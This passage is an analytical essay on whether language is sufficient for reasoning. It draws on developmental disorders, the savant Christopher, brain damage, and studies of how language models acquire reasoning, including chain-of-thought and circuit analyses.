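Down syndrome is a poor example of spared language. Bates says that people with it usually have language at or below their mental age, and Perovic and Wexler, in *The effect of age on language in adults with intellectual disabilities*, likewise describe language as more vulnerable in Down syndrome than in Williams syndrome. Fedorenko and colleagues cite Jean Rondal's 1995 book *Exceptional Language Development in Down Syndrome*, whose subject, Françoise, is listed in *Cases of Exceptional Language in Mental Retardation and Down Syndrome* among a small number of unusual individuals. Her case could refute the claim that language guarantees normal reasoning, but it reveals little about Down syndrome in general.

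Fedorenko's team also say that schizophrenia can impair thinking while sparing language. However, clinicians often recognise disordered thinking from speech that wanders or is incoherent. These patients' language may be largely normal if language means only forming and understanding individual sentences, but it is impaired if language also includes connecting one sentence sensibly to the next.

Brain damage in adults provides clearer cases. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* reports the scores of 227 patients with damage to one side of the brain and 165 healthy people on a difficult missing-pattern test. Only patients with frontal lobe damage did badly, and they did worse if the damage was on the right than if it was on the left. Most people's language depends mainly on the left side, so many of the patients with the lowest scores probably still spoke normally.

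Some patients with frontal damage understand a rule but fail to apply it, which the neuroscientist John Duncan calls goal neglect. *Binet's Error* describes a test in which people watch pairs of letters and digits flash past, report only the letters on one side, and switch sides when cued. The experimenters check that everyone understands and remembers the instructions, but the patients often don't follow them. Failing to act on a rule is different from failing to draw a conclusion. But it does show that having the right words is not enough to direct one's own behaviour, which Vygotsky thought children learn to do by using words.

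### Christopher

*The Signs of a Savant*, by Smith, Tsimpli and colleagues, describes a man called Christopher who can read, write, speak and translate more than twenty languages, with varying fluency. He can't look after himself or play noughts and crosses. His test scores, shown in the table, are very uneven. The average for each test is 100.

| Test | Christopher's score |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary in English | 121 |
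| Vocabulary in German | 114 |
| Vocabulary in French | 110 |
| Vocabulary in Spanish | 89 |
| Verbal IQ, at 13 and 27 | 89 and 98 |
| Non-verbal ("performance") IQ, at 13 and 27 | 42 and 52 |
| Missing patterns, at 14 and 32 | 75 and 76 |
| Drawing a person, at 14 and 32 | 40 and 63 |

His English grammar is excellent. Smith and Tsimpli (1991), in *Linguistic modularity?*, read him sentences such as "The cat the cow chases is black" and asked him to choose the matching picture from four. He made only two mistakes on the whole test, both when he was rushing.

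Christopher's lowest scores probably make his reasoning look worse than it is. He is short-sighted, has trouble finding his way around, and has severe apraxia, a difficulty in planning and copying movements, so he would draw badly however well he reasoned. Bates asks whether he is a language savant or just "a man with normal language but severely impaired visual-spatial skills". The missing-pattern test is a fairer measure of reasoning because it doesn't involve drawing, although it still depends on seeing how shapes are related. At 14 he scored at the fifth percentile for his age on this test.

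He also has difficulties that poor drawing can't explain. He fails several versions of the usual false-belief test about a moved toy. Yet he passes versions of a test in which a sweet packet contains a pencil and he must say what someone who hasn't looked inside will think is in it. He can therefore sometimes work out that another person is mistaken, but not reliably. Smith and colleagues connect these mixed results with his mild autism.

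### Poor reasoning is still reasoning

If Christopher reasons badly, his case refutes the claim that language guarantees normal reasoning, but not the weaker claim that it guarantees some reasoning, because he clearly can reason.

Smith and Tsimpli gave him 35 short written dialogues, each followed by a question to answer with "yes", "no" or "don't know". In one of them, Angela says that either Bill stole the bicycle or he was given it, and Mary says that Bill never steals. The question is whether Bill was given the bicycle, which has to be worked out by elimination. Other dialogues required a different inference, such as drawing a conclusion from "If George comes I shan't be able to play" and the news that George is coming.

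Christopher answered almost all of the questions correctly in six and a half minutes, although the researchers made him read everything aloud. His only mistakes were on trick questions that switched the speakers' names. The test had few examples of each kind of inference, and a person could answer some of the questions by association, such as saying "no" to whether Alan had a good summer just because Alan mentioned prison. Association is a less plausible explanation for the bicycle question, since stealing is the only way of getting it that Mary mentions, and the right answer is that Bill was given it.

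People with Williams syndrome also reason to some extent. Five-year-olds usually choose the certain cup in the four-cup task, so an adult with the syndrome who matches a five-year-old at finding missing patterns may well be able to reason by elimination too.

Bates also argues that learning grammar can't require more intelligence than a young child has, since typical children learn most of their grammar between the ages of about one and a half and three. She estimates that Christopher's non-verbal ability is like that of a child between five and ten, depending on the test, so it is not surprising that he could learn English grammar. She compares him to a carpenter who builds a two-storey house with a hammer and a handsaw because he has plenty of time and no other job.

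According to Bates, children with Williams syndrome don't begin to use grammar until their vocabulary and general mental ability are like those of a typical two-year-old. This suggests that learning a language may first require some mental abilities. If those abilities include simple reasoning, everyone who learns a language can reason a little, but the reasoning comes before the language, as Descartes thought.

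Adults with brain damage could provide a stricter test, because they might lose the ability to reason after having learned a language. Patients with frontal damage do badly on hard puzzles, but they have not lost all ability to think, since they can still understand and remember a set of instructions.

### Can anyone follow a conversation without reasoning?

In another of Christopher's dialogues, John offers Mary some coffee and she replies, "Coffee would keep me awake." Most people conclude she doesn't want any, because they assume she wants to sleep. If she had an essay to finish by morning, the same reply could mean yes. Knowing the meaning of every word and the sentence's structure is not enough to tell which she means.

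Even single words can require this kind of inference. The Hindi word "magar" can mean "but" or "crocodile". Neil Smith read Christopher a story about a monkey in a tree by a river. When a "magar" came swimming up, Christopher translated the word as "but". He also translated a Swedish sentence about a cat purring on a girl's lap as "The cat spins in her knee." He starts translating at once, goes word by word, and seems untroubled when the result makes no sense.

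These translations show what language might be like without reasoning about what a speaker is likely to mean. But when Ianthi Tsimpli went through an Italian passage with Christopher a second time, he added a phrase he had left out and rearranged the sentence sensibly. So he seems able to use context, though he often doesn't.

Fedorenko's team considers language intact if a person can understand words and build sentences from them, even if they have trouble in conversation. By this definition, people with Williams syndrome have fairly good language. Achimova and colleagues tested 32 of them on words such as "all", "some" and "or". The participants heard a prediction, for example that all of the clouds on a screen would turn grey, saw what happened, and said whether the prediction was right. They were correct 93 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for other adults. The participants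 with Williams syndrome found "not all" hardest, and half of them made at least one mistake with it.

The same people then saw, for example, a group of green trees and had to choose between "some of the trees are green" and "all of the trees are green". Both sentences are true, but "all" is the better description because it tells the listener more. The participants chose the better description 96 per cent of the time, so they could make at least this simple judgement about what a helpful speaker would say.

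People with Williams syndrome have more trouble when they have to work out a speaker's intentions. Achimova and colleagues mention a study in which they often failed to tell ironic jokes from lies. Someone who says "Lovely weather" in a storm is saying something false whether she is joking or lying, so the listener has to work out whether she expects to be believed. A review, *Autistic Traits, Pragmatic Difficulties, and Adaptive Outcomes in Williams Syndrome* (2026), finds consistent difficulties with using language in context. If language includes this skill, people with Williams syndrome are not examples of normal language with poor reasoning.

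Whether language is sufficient for reasoning therefore depends on what "language" and "reasoning" mean.

| "Having a language" means | Does it guarantee normal reasoning? | Does it guarantee some reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing its words and grammar | No. Christopher knows English well but does badly on several reasoning tests | Unknown. The people described here can all reason to some extent |
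| Following ordinary conversation | Probably not. Some people with brain damage seem to talk normally but have trouble solving problems | Yes, because following a conversation involves reasoning |

The "yes" in the table resembles Davidson's claim that only a creature with beliefs can speak. It is true because of what we included in "language", so it doesn't show that words and grammar produce the ability to reason.

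To settle the unknown case, researchers would have to find someone who knows the words and grammar of a language but can't reason at all. That person might be able to tell that "The cats is black" is ungrammatical, and might translate word for word as Christopher sometimes does, but couldn't work out whether Mary wanted the coffee or how Bill got the bicycle.

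## Language models and whether training on text is enough for reasoning

Nobody has found a person who is fluent in a language but cannot reason, though a few years ago some language models seemed close to fitting that description. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, wrote fluent English and could add two-digit numbers, but it usually failed to multiply them. Language models now prove theorems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Whether this shows that language is enough for reasoning depends on how the models learned to do it.

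Developers first train a language model to predict text. The model processes part of a document and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A program then slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections in the model's neural network to make the actual next word more probable, and repeats this over a vast collection of documents. Developers usually then train the model on examples of good answers and people's ratings of its replies. They may also give it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as equations or programming exercises. The model tries each problem many times, and the training makes it more likely to write the kinds of steps that led to correct answers. Many models also learn from images and can use tools such as a calculator or a search engine.

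A language model can learn that "morning" often follows "Good" by little more than counting. It is harder to complete "The spoon is to the left of the plate and the plate is to the left of the knife, so the knife is to the … of the spoon." The answer, "right", does not occur earlier in the sentence, so a model that only repeats a recent word will get it wrong. A model that reliably completes such sentences has to use the information in them somehow.

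### Riley's argument from neuroscience

In November 2025 Benjamin Riley, the founder of a venture called Cognitive Resonance, argued in The Verge that language models will not become as intelligent as people. Futurism's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent* presented his essay as bad news for an industry that has staked its hopes on them. Riley's main argument is roughly this:

1. In people, thinking is largely independent of language.
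2. Language models are, at their core, models of language.
3. Therefore we have little reason to believe that better models of language will match or surpass human intelligence.

Riley supports the first premise with Fedorenko's review of brain scans and aphasia, and with the example of infants, who explore and learn before they can talk. This is good evidence that many kinds of thinking can happen without language, but it doesn't settle whether people need language to develop some of them. The second premise is a fair description of the first stage of training.

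Even if people do not need language to think, modelling language could still be enough for a machine to think. Similarly, a chess player does not need to write down her moves, and she presumably uses different parts of her brain to write and to play. Yet the written records of many games contain a great deal of information about how to play well. A network trained only on these records that could reliably predict the next move of strong players would have learned to play chess.

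In *The Larger Language Mistake*, the blogger rollofthedice2 objects to Riley that Fedorenko's team found separate brain networks for language and reasoning, which does not imply separate information. Her team also wrote that language "reflects" the sophistication of human thought, and the blogger argues that a reflection has to share some structure with what it reflects.

Riley could repair his argument by adding a premise about what training on text can produce. The premise might be that it produces only a counterpart of the brain's language network. Since that network does not do the reasoning in people, a model with nothing else would presumably not reason either. Or the premise might be that text leaves out something a learner needs to reason. Both premises are about machines and texts, so brain scans of people cannot establish them. Researchers have to study what the models do and how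 they do it.

Riley gives some support for the second premise. People know how to ride a bike or solve a jigsaw puzzle but can't fully explain how, so no text contains all of their knowledge. Rollofthedice2 replies that a detailed enough description lets a reader infer much of what riding a bike involves. That seems right, although the reader may still lack the skill to balance and steer. Lacking that skill is different from being unable to draw conclusions, so knowledge that people can't put into words may not limit a model's reasoning, even though it limits what the model can learn from text.

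Riley also points out that people who lose their language can still think, while a language model without language is left with "literally nothing at all". This compares a person losing one ability with a model losing everything. As rollofthedice2 says, a brain without any neural activity has nothing left either. A fairer test would be to remove only the parts of a model that handle grammar and see whether it can still do arithmetic.

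Finally, Riley argues that great discoveries come from dissatisfaction with existing ideas, such as Einstein's with the physics of his day. A model has no reason to be dissatisfied with its training data, so Riley expects it only to recombine what people have already written. Even if he is right, his argument is about originality rather than reasoning, since a student who proves a well-known theorem for homework is reasoning without discovering anything new.

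### Knowing a language and using it to reason

In 2024 Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, warned against two mistakes. One is to assume that whatever is good at language must be good at thinking, and the other is to assume that whatever is bad at thinking must be bad at language. They recommended testing two abilities separately:

- **Formal competence** is knowing the words of a language and the rules for combining them. For example, English speakers say "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", not "is asleep", although the nearest noun, "bedroom", is singular.
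- **Functional competence** is using language to get things done. It includes reasoning about a problem, keeping track of who is where in a story, and working out what a speaker wants.

A language model could handle the form of a sentence without being able to infer what follows from it. Earlier models, for example, could handle the form of sentences like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but had trouble inferring that if the syntax is better, the semantics must be better too.

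Mahowald and colleagues based the distinction between formal and functional competence on the human brain, which uses different areas for grammar and reasoning. They thought that learning to predict words would give a model the first but not necessarily the second. As evidence, they cited GPT-3's trouble with harder sums, GPT-4's trouble with large numbers, and failures on logic problems with several steps. The best models have since overcome these failures, so they are no longer evidence of what language models can do.

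The distinction is still useful. GPT-3 had a good command of English but was bad at multiplication, so a command of words and grammar does not guarantee good reasoning in machines. In this respect GPT-3 was like Christopher. The later successes do not refute Mahowald's team, who expressly allowed that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much of functional competence. People put a lot of their knowledge into words, and a model can learn it from those words even if people did not think of it in words.

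### What a learner can recover from text

Lupyan and colleagues go further and argue that language is especially good material for learning to reason, because earlier generations have already put many useful distinctions into words. A learner who picks up a word like "seven", "cousin" or "debt" also learns the distinction it marks, without having to discover it. The vocabulary of a language is therefore a compressed description of the world as people see it.

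Their second point is that working out what a text is about helps to predict many kinds of text. Someone guessing the next line of a recipe will do better if she knows what heat does to an egg. Knowing how to add helps in the same way. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and even a huge collection of documents will contain only some of them. Training rewards better predictions, so it favours learning a method of adding, which also works on sums missing from the documents, over memorising the ones that appear.

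Lupyan's team also report that networks become systematic by learning language. A trained language model responds sensibly to both "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary", whereas an untrained network that responds sensibly to one need not do so for the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that networks without symbols could not explain this ability. If Lupyan's team are right, a network can acquire it from examples, whether or not it develops what Fodor would have called symbols.

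One difficulty is that models process vastly more language than any person hears or reads, so they may learn from text what a child has to learn in some other way. Another is that text is incomplete. Mahowald's team point out that people are more likely to mention what is new or unusual than what everybody knows. Few people would write, for example, that a cup left on a table before lunch was still there afterwards.

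This incompleteness seems to affect some kinds of knowledge more than others. In *The role of language in human and machine intelligence*, Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues summarise a 2025 symposium at which Anna Ivanova reported that language models had consistent gaps in their physical and spatial knowledge but had surprisingly extensive social knowledge. This is roughly what one would expect if people write more about social matters than about physical objects. The finding supports Riley's view that text leaves things out, but it is not evidence that text leaves out reasoning, since someone who wrongly believes that a door opens inwards may still reason correctly about where to put the sofa.

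### Proofs and pictures

Language models now find proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before, so they can't have copied these proofs from their training data. It is also implausible that they merely strung together phrases that often occur near each other, since a proof fails if any step does not follow. Claims from 2024 and earlier that language models cannot carry out long formal arguments are therefore out of date.

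Searle would say that the models understand nothing, like the man in the Chinese room. Proving a harder theorem would not meet his objection, because it applies to anything that manipulates symbols, however well. But anyone who judges reasoning by whether a system can get from premises to conclusions that follow from them, including in new cases, should accept that these models reason.

Models have had more trouble with pictures. Saeed, Tse and colleagues (2026) write in *Can machines reason non-verbally?* that even advanced systems struggle to complete abstract visual patterns. They cite a benchmark of visual puzzles on which leading models scored about 25 per cent, close to chance, while people scored 56 per cent. But the benchmark dates from February 2025, so we can infer little from these scores about the models of late 2026.

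These failures fit the idea that text is a poor way to learn to see, but they need not come from poor reasoning. If a model misreads the hour hand of a clock but correctly works out the time until noon from that reading, its mistake is in perception. Christopher's short sight made his scores on visual tests hard to interpret for the same reason.

### How much of the success comes from text?

The proofs do not show that predicting text is enough for reasoning, because current models have usually also practised on problems with checkable answers. However, that practice can't have supplied all of their ability. A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 50 tries will succeed about 20 times in 1,000, and training can strengthen whatever it did those times. If it never succeeds, there is nothing to strengthen. So a model must already be able to solve some problems, perhaps much easier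 ones, before it can learn from being right. If its earlier training was all on text, that initial ability came from text.

The practice then adds information that the text does not contain, about which of the model's own attempts were correct. Mathematics students also get both, from a textbook and from a teacher who marks their exercises. The successes in mathematics are therefore good evidence that text and feedback together can be sufficient for formal reasoning, but much weaker evidence about text alone.

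The text that models learn from includes equations and computer programs as well as public languages such as English. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, cite research suggesting that the amount of arithmetic and code in the training data can substantially affect what a model can do. A model might have learned some of its reasoning from these other symbol systems. If so, its success would support the view that reasoning can be learned from symbols, but would not show that words are the symbols that matter.

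### Written steps and internal states

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer a hard question. This often improves the answer, and Lupyan's team compare it to inner speech. Both raise the question of whether the reasoning happens through the words or the words only accompany it.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) compared how much models write with how long people take to solve the same problems. Each of 120 people answered 40 of 160 problems, and several models answered all of them. Every problem described two events and asked which of two explanations better connected them. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later the performers have to make something seem like part of the act. The better answer is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, which is more likely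 than that he jumped up in front of everyone.

Models tended to write more on the problems that took people longer. After Arthur controlled for problem length, the correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.55. The same problems were also hard for both people and models. People were right 83 per cent of the time on problems that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 48 per cent on those it got wrong, which is about what guessing would give.

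Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning about the problems, since a model that had memorised the answers should have got nearly all of them right. That is a good argument against memorisation, but the errors could also come from faults in the official answers. If people do no better than chance on a problem, its official answer may not be the better explanation. The correlation with people's response times is harder to explain this way, but it shows only that the same problems are demanding for both people and models, not that they solve them by the same method.

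Other findings suggest that the words themselves are sometimes unimportant. Arthur cites studies in which models benefited from chains of thought that mixed several languages, and in which meaningless filler helped as much as written steps on some tasks. Filler can help because the network does another round of computation for each piece of text it produces, so it does more computation before answering. Writing a chain of thought can also make models perform worse on some tasks, as Thomas Griffiths discussed at Lupyan and colleagues' symposium.

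Hao and colleagues (2025) describe models that reason without writing out any steps. Normally a model turns its internal state, a long list of numbers, into a word, adds the word to the text and then processes the longer text. In Hao's method, the model instead uses the internal state directly as its next input, so it can work through several steps before it produces a word.

A model can therefore sometimes reason without writing words. This is evidence against online necessity in machines, as G.S.'s success is in people. It isn't evidence against developmental necessity, because Hao's models had first learned from text. It also leaves open whether the models' internal states work like sentences in a mental language, since Fodor's mental sentences contain no English words either.

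### Separate circuits for grammar and arithmetic

Riley may be assuming that training on text produces only a counterpart of the language network. Researchers can test this by looking inside models for a *circuit*, a small part of the model that is enough to do a particular task. For example, a model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". To test a possible circuit for this task, researchers run the model on the first phrase but replace the activity on every connection outside the circuit with the activity that the second phrase produces. If the model still gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the circuit is enough for the task.

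There are two ways to compare circuits. One is to count the connections they share and divide by the number that belong to at least one of them. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, the overlap is 20/180, or about 0.11. The other is to see how well the circuit for one task does another task, using this formula:

faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score on the altered input) / (score of the whole model − score on the altered input)

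Suppose the score measures how much more strongly the model predicts "are" than "is". In a made-up example, the whole model scores 4 on "The keys on the cabinet" and −4 on "The key on the cabinet", and a circuit borrowed from another task scores 2 on the first phrase. The circuit's faithfulness is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75, which means it recovers 75% of the difference between the whole model's two scores.

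Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared circuits in five models for five tasks testing formal competence and five testing functional competence. The circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with those for functional tasks, but they also overlapped little with one another, so the models had no single area for language like the one in the brain. However, circuits for formal tasks performed better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. Hanna and colleagues conclude that formal tasks may share some mechanisms even though a unified language network "remains elusive".

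In a narrower study, also of five models, Kisako and colleagues compared language with arithmetic. Some of their tasks use different symbols for the same calculation, and others use the same symbols for different purposes.

| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate, in digits | 2 * 1 + 3 = | 5 |
| Calculate, in words | two times one plus three equals | five |
| Spell out without calculating | 2 * 1 + 3 | two times one plus three |
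| Find what to calculate first | 6 + 2 * 5 | 2 * 5 |
| Find the main word of the innermost phrase | many students study | students |
| Make the verb agree | The keys on the cabinet | are |

The circuits for calculating in digits and in words were relatively similar. The model used different circuits to spell out an expression and to calculate it, although the input was the same. The circuit evidently depended more on the task than on whether the model was processing words. Circuits for arithmetic and circuits for language did poorly on each other's tasks. Even for the two tasks about structure, finding what to calculate first and finding the main word, neither circuit could do the other's task.

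This resembles the separation in people but differs in some ways. S.A. followed the brackets in his sums, whereas the models' circuit for deciding what to calculate first did not transfer well to calculating. Kisako and colleagues suspect that models may do such sums with a collection of shortcuts. A model might estimate the size of the answer and work out its last digit separately.

The study is limited because the models were small and the researchers looked mainly at the first piece of each answer. They also included word problems, but no model got more than 37 per cent of these right, so the results provide little evidence about reasoning from a story. Also, two circuits that share few connections may still depend heavily on those connections.

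Still, both studies are evidence that training on text alone can produce mechanisms for arithmetic, and that these work largely apart from the mechanisms for grammar. Lupyan's team argue that language could shape people's reasoning even though separate brain areas handle language and reasoning. This can happen in at least one kind of learner, since the models learned arithmetic from text but use largely separate circuits for it.

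### Machines that reason without learning a language

Training on text might be enough for machine reasoning without being necessary. Programs that play board games search through possible moves and replies to find a good plan, and some have learned to play well without training on language. If looking ahead this way counts as reasoning, machines do not need language for it. They may still need symbols, as Newell and Simon thought, since such a program has to represent the pieces and their positions.

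Saeed and colleagues trained their own network to solve visual puzzles in which shapes move across a grid according to a hidden rule and one square is missing. They trained it first on 852 puzzles of other kinds, then on 32 of this kind. The network estimated how likely each possible answer was to be right from the grid completed with that answer, and the system chose the answer with the highest estimate. On 379 new puzzles, the system did better than human participants.

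This result seems to count against the prediction by Lupyan's team that networks without language will struggle to reason about relations, since these puzzles are about relations between shapes.

A network could learn to pick the right answers without finding the rule, because wrong answers in a set of puzzles sometimes look different from right ones. This can happen, for example, when the designers make the wrong answers by changing one detail of the right answer. Researchers could test for this by showing the network the possible answers without the rest of the grid. If it still chose well, it would not be solving the puzzles.

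Even if the network finds the rules, it does so only in puzzles much like those it learned from. The network and the game programs are evidence that a machine can do particular kinds of reasoning without language. They do not refute the narrower claim that a machine needs language to reason about a wide range of subjects, as people do.

### How to isolate the contribution of text

Lupyan's team propose comparing networks trained with and without language. Comparing networks trained on text with networks trained on video would be a start, but text contains several things that could each help with reasoning. A better experiment would be to train networks of the same design on materials that separate these factors.

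| First stage of training | Grammar | Facts about the world | Worked-out arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose, without equations or code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same prose, without explanations or arguments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prose with its nouns and verbs swapped at random | Yes | No | No |
| Video without speech or writing | No | Yes | No |
| Proofs in logical notation | No | No | Yes |

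Every network would then practice on the same wordless puzzles, with the same feedback about which answers were correct. Another network would get only this practice, to show how much a network learns from the puzzles alone. Finally, the researchers would test all the networks on new kinds of wordless puzzles.

If the network trained on video did as well as the one trained on ordinary prose, language would have no special advantage for these puzzles. If the network trained on scrambled prose also did well, and the one trained on video did not, grammar would be the likely cause. If removing the arguments from the prose made a large difference, the model's ability would come from the reasoning that people had written down, not just from learning their language. If the network trained on logical notation did best, the important factor would be a suitable symbol system, with or without words.

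Researchers would also need to consider the amount of training, because an hour of video takes up far more storage than a long book but may contain less that helps with puzzles. They could vary the amount of each material and measure how quickly each network improves, instead of comparing the networks at a single amount.

The tests may not measure the same thing in different learners. Sean Trott raised this problem at the 2025 symposium. He had found that a model trained on the statistics of language was somewhat sensitive to what characters in a story believed, though less so than most people. It was unclear whether the test measured the same ability in both. A network trained on video might also fail a puzzle only because it had never seen a grid with a missing square. Researchers should therefore first test it on puzzles that have the same layout but need no reasoning, such as finding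 the square that matches a given one.
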